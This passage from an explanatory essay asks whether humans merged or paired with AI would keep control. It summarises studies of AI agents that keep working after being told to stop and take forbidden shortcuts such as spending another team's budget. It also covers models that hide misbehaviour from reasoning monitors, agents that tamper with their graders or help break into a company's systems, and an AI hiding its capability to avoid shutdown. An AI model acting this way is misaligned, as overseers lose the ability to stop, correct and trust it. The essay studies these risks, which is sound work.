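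However, no model complied in every scenario, and Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of tests on the second set of tasks. When the agents had no way to check a request, Qwen's failure rate on that set rose to 47.5 per cent and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 per cent. In the developers' sessions, about three-fifths of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. An agent that keeps working to finish a job has no obvious plan against anyone, but its goal still prevails over that of the person who asked it to stop.

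Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models office tasks with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as using another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those. Two of the eight versions of each task permitted the shortcut. Making the official procedure impossible to complete raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. If AI partners behave the same way, they will be least likely to follow a person's instructions when doing so would prevent them from finishing the task.

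Lo and Zhao cite two more worrying cases. Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid the misbehaviour and carried on misbehaving. In a test at OpenAI in 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of what the agents did in the test was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

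Lo and Zhao's own model suggests why heavier penalties might not help. If the people judging an AI make mistakes, penalties have to be strong enough to discourage it from serving itself, but not so strong that pretending to comply becomes the better strategy. Mohseni describes a similar problem with the off switch. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI that values continuing to run does better by hiding its ability, even if it shares their goals. Concealment would therefore not be evidence that its goals differ from theirs.

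How faithful the AI would have to be depends on how much it could do with the resources it leaves to people. Mohseni gives the AI a weighted sum like the one for a joined pair, with weight *α* on human welfare and 1 − *α* on its own goal. Once it no longer needs people, they can be better off than before AI only if

*α* ≥ *κx* / (*κx* + *b*),

where *κ* is what the AI achieves per unit of resources, *x* is the share that people need, and *b* is their welfare before AI, about 0.63 in his formula. With *x* at a quarter, *α* has to be at least 0.28 when *κ* is 1, 0.80 when it is 10 and 0.98 when it is 100. These figures depend on the units, and the trend assumes that the AI always has a use for more resources. If resources became more productive in human hands as fast as in the AI's, the required weight would stop rising short of 1.

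The tests therefore give the second position limited support. Training has produced AI systems that, during ordinary work, nearly always stop when a verified person tells them to, but nobody has tested a system far more capable than its testers. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, also raised a problem for supporters of merging in a comment quoted under niplav's post. He argued that if merging is safe only with an AI that already shares human goals, someone who has such an AI doesn't need the merger.

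### A new agent

Both parts might also change so much that neither governs. *Why Humans and AI Must Co-Evolve into a Single Organism*, a forum post, describes people, institutions and AI systems as partners in one larger organism. It argues from biology that systems of many small agents tend to evolve a central coordinator, such as a brain, which lasts only while its signals suit the parts. For a single person, Tim Urban's 2017 account of Musk's plan, which niplav quotes, describes an AI whose disagreements would feel like an argument with oneself. After years of learning from each other, the two might have goals that neither started with, and it might then make little sense to ask which of them governs.

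The swap test can still say something, as long as the swap takes place before the joining. Put the two sets of goals on one scale, with the person at 0 and the AI at 100. Each week the person moves a fraction *p* of the remaining distance towards the AI, and the AI moves a fraction *q* towards the person. They end up together at

100 · *p* / (*p* + *q*).

Suppose the person's goals start at 0 on a scale and the AI's at 100. If the person moves 3 per cent of the way towards the AI each week and the AI moves 1 per cent of the way towards the person, they meet at 75. If a different person started at 40, the pair would meet at 85. Changing the person's goals by 40 points changes the result by only 10, so the person has a quarter of the influence and the AI has the rest.

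In this model, the part that learns more slowly has more influence. An AI that stopped learning before the operation would have *q* = 0, and the person would eventually move all the way to 100. The two would then agree about everything, so the conflict test would detect no conflict. A chatbot that quickly adopts whatever its user thinks would be near the other extreme.

If the two learned at similar speeds, it would be fair to say that neither governs, but more accurate to say that both do, about equally. "Neither governs" would be literally true only if the result depended on neither starting point. That could happen if a company's updates kept pulling both partners towards 60, but then changing the company's goals would move the pair, so the company would govern. Real goals are also more complicated than a position on a line, and two partners might come to care about something neither had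 thought of before.

A person who merged with an AI might not survive in any sense they care about. Astral Codex Ten argues that truly merging with AI would mean rewiring every section of the brain, and that it is unclear in what sense the result would still be the same person's brain.

### Competition between pairs

Even if the second position is right and every person governs their own pair, people might still lose control over what happens to their society, because the pairs would compete with one another.

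Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought. About 60 per cent of US national income, for example, pays for labour. As AI replaces that work, these systems would have less incentive to give people what they want. Firms that kept strict human oversight would lose ground to firms that handed control to AI. They argue that people could lose influence in this way without AI systems coordinating to seize power, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

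An example with invented numbers shows how deference could spread without anyone choosing it. In one trade, careful pairs do 90 units of work a year. The person reviews the decisions, and their goals prevail in 90 per cent of conflicts. Deferring pairs do the other 10 units. The person approves nearly everything unread, and their goals prevail in 20 per cent of conflicts. Deferring pairs are quicker and cheaper, so their work grows by 30 per cent a year, while the careful pairs' work grows by 5 per cent.

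The human side wins 83 per cent of conflicts across the trade at first, about 56 per cent after ten years, and about 39 per cent after fifteen. No pair has changed its habits in that time, and the careful pairs have had more work every year, so none of them has had an obvious reason to complain. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but their share of influence shrinks. They call disempowerment absolute if people can no longer meet their basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

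The example depends on deference to the AI being an advantage. If approving work without reading it led to expensive mistakes, clients might return to the careful pairs, and a law making owners liable for their AI's decisions would strengthen that effect. If the AI systems closely shared their users' goals, users would have few conflicts with them to lose. But each AI would still help its user compete against the others, and competition can leave a trade in a state that none of its members wanted.

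Mohseni calculates what it would take to stop a worse kind of spread, in which some AI variants keep resources that faithful variants leave to people. The unfaithful variants spread unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the share they withhold. If that share is a quarter, catching half of them and confiscating 40 per cent of their resources is not enough, because the expected penalty is only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If other AI systems do the monitoring, detection gets worse as unfaithful variants become common among the monitors.

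Lo and Zhao describe a force that works in the other direction. Copies of one AI share software and computers, so a single fault can bring down many of them at once, and people then help decide which to restore. If people favour AI systems that have helped them, helpfulness can spread even though it uses up resources in normal times. This happens only while people can tell which systems helped and the systems need people to recover. Checking which systems helped takes effort and benefits everyone, so each person has a reason to leave it to others.

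Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind leave out conflict. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as including only the feedback that makes things worse, with society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect firms that profit from AI to spend money to influence law and public opinion. The two sides disagree about how strong the opposition would be, and neither has measured it.

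Treating competition as a threat to human values may also be too simple. In a 2025 keynote, Beren Millidge argued that human values themselves evolved through competition (*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*). But those competitors were living things that had bodies and died, and AI systems would compete under different conditions.

### Where the analogies fail

*The Selfish Machine* warns against projecting traits that natural selection gave living things, such as selfishness and aggression, onto machines, which have a different origin. A fungus acts as if it wants to produce spores, and it cannot stop. Developers design an AI's training and can retrain the AI if they dislike the result. An AI need not want to survive or reproduce.

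Selection can still act on AI systems, whatever they want. Lo and Zhao point out that systems whose behaviour leads people to run more copies of them will become more common. An observer could then describe these systems as if they had goals, as biologists do with genes. Much of this selection happens when companies choose which models to keep, so it resembles the breeding of farm animals more than evolution in the wild. Breeders don't always get what they intended, but they can choose which traits to favour.

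Copying also weakens shared fate, because an AI that ruined its user would carry on in its other copies. The person has no copies.

Rainey warned that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Even that outcome assumes the stronger partner will keep needing the weaker one. Mohseni mentions *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria altogether after it acquired another way to do the job it still needed them for. He also points out that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

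### The choice not to join

A healthy adult can refuse an implant, or choose a less capable AI that is easier to check and replace, whereas an ant can't decline an infection and Childeric had little say in who became mayor of the palace. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

It may be sensible to refuse even a good offer. In Mohseni's model, a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. Suppose a person's situation is worth 5 to them now, and a company offers an implant on terms that would make it worth 8. After the operation the company can change the terms, and removing the implant would leave the person with 2, so the company has to offer only slightly more than 2 to keep its customer. Someone who expects this will refuse, and both sides lose a deal that would have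 suited them. Mohseni's remedy is to bind the stronger party while the weaker one still has leverage. For an implant, that would mean settling before the surgery who may update it and who pays for its removal.

The disadvantages of refusal may grow over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who avoid AI to find it harder to take part in culture and social life as more of both passes through AI. In the invented trade, a person who chose the careful kind of pair would keep most of the control over their work but lose some of their share of the trade. A rule that made every pair review its decisions would remove that disadvantage, but it would slow everyone's work and have to cover competitors in other countries too.
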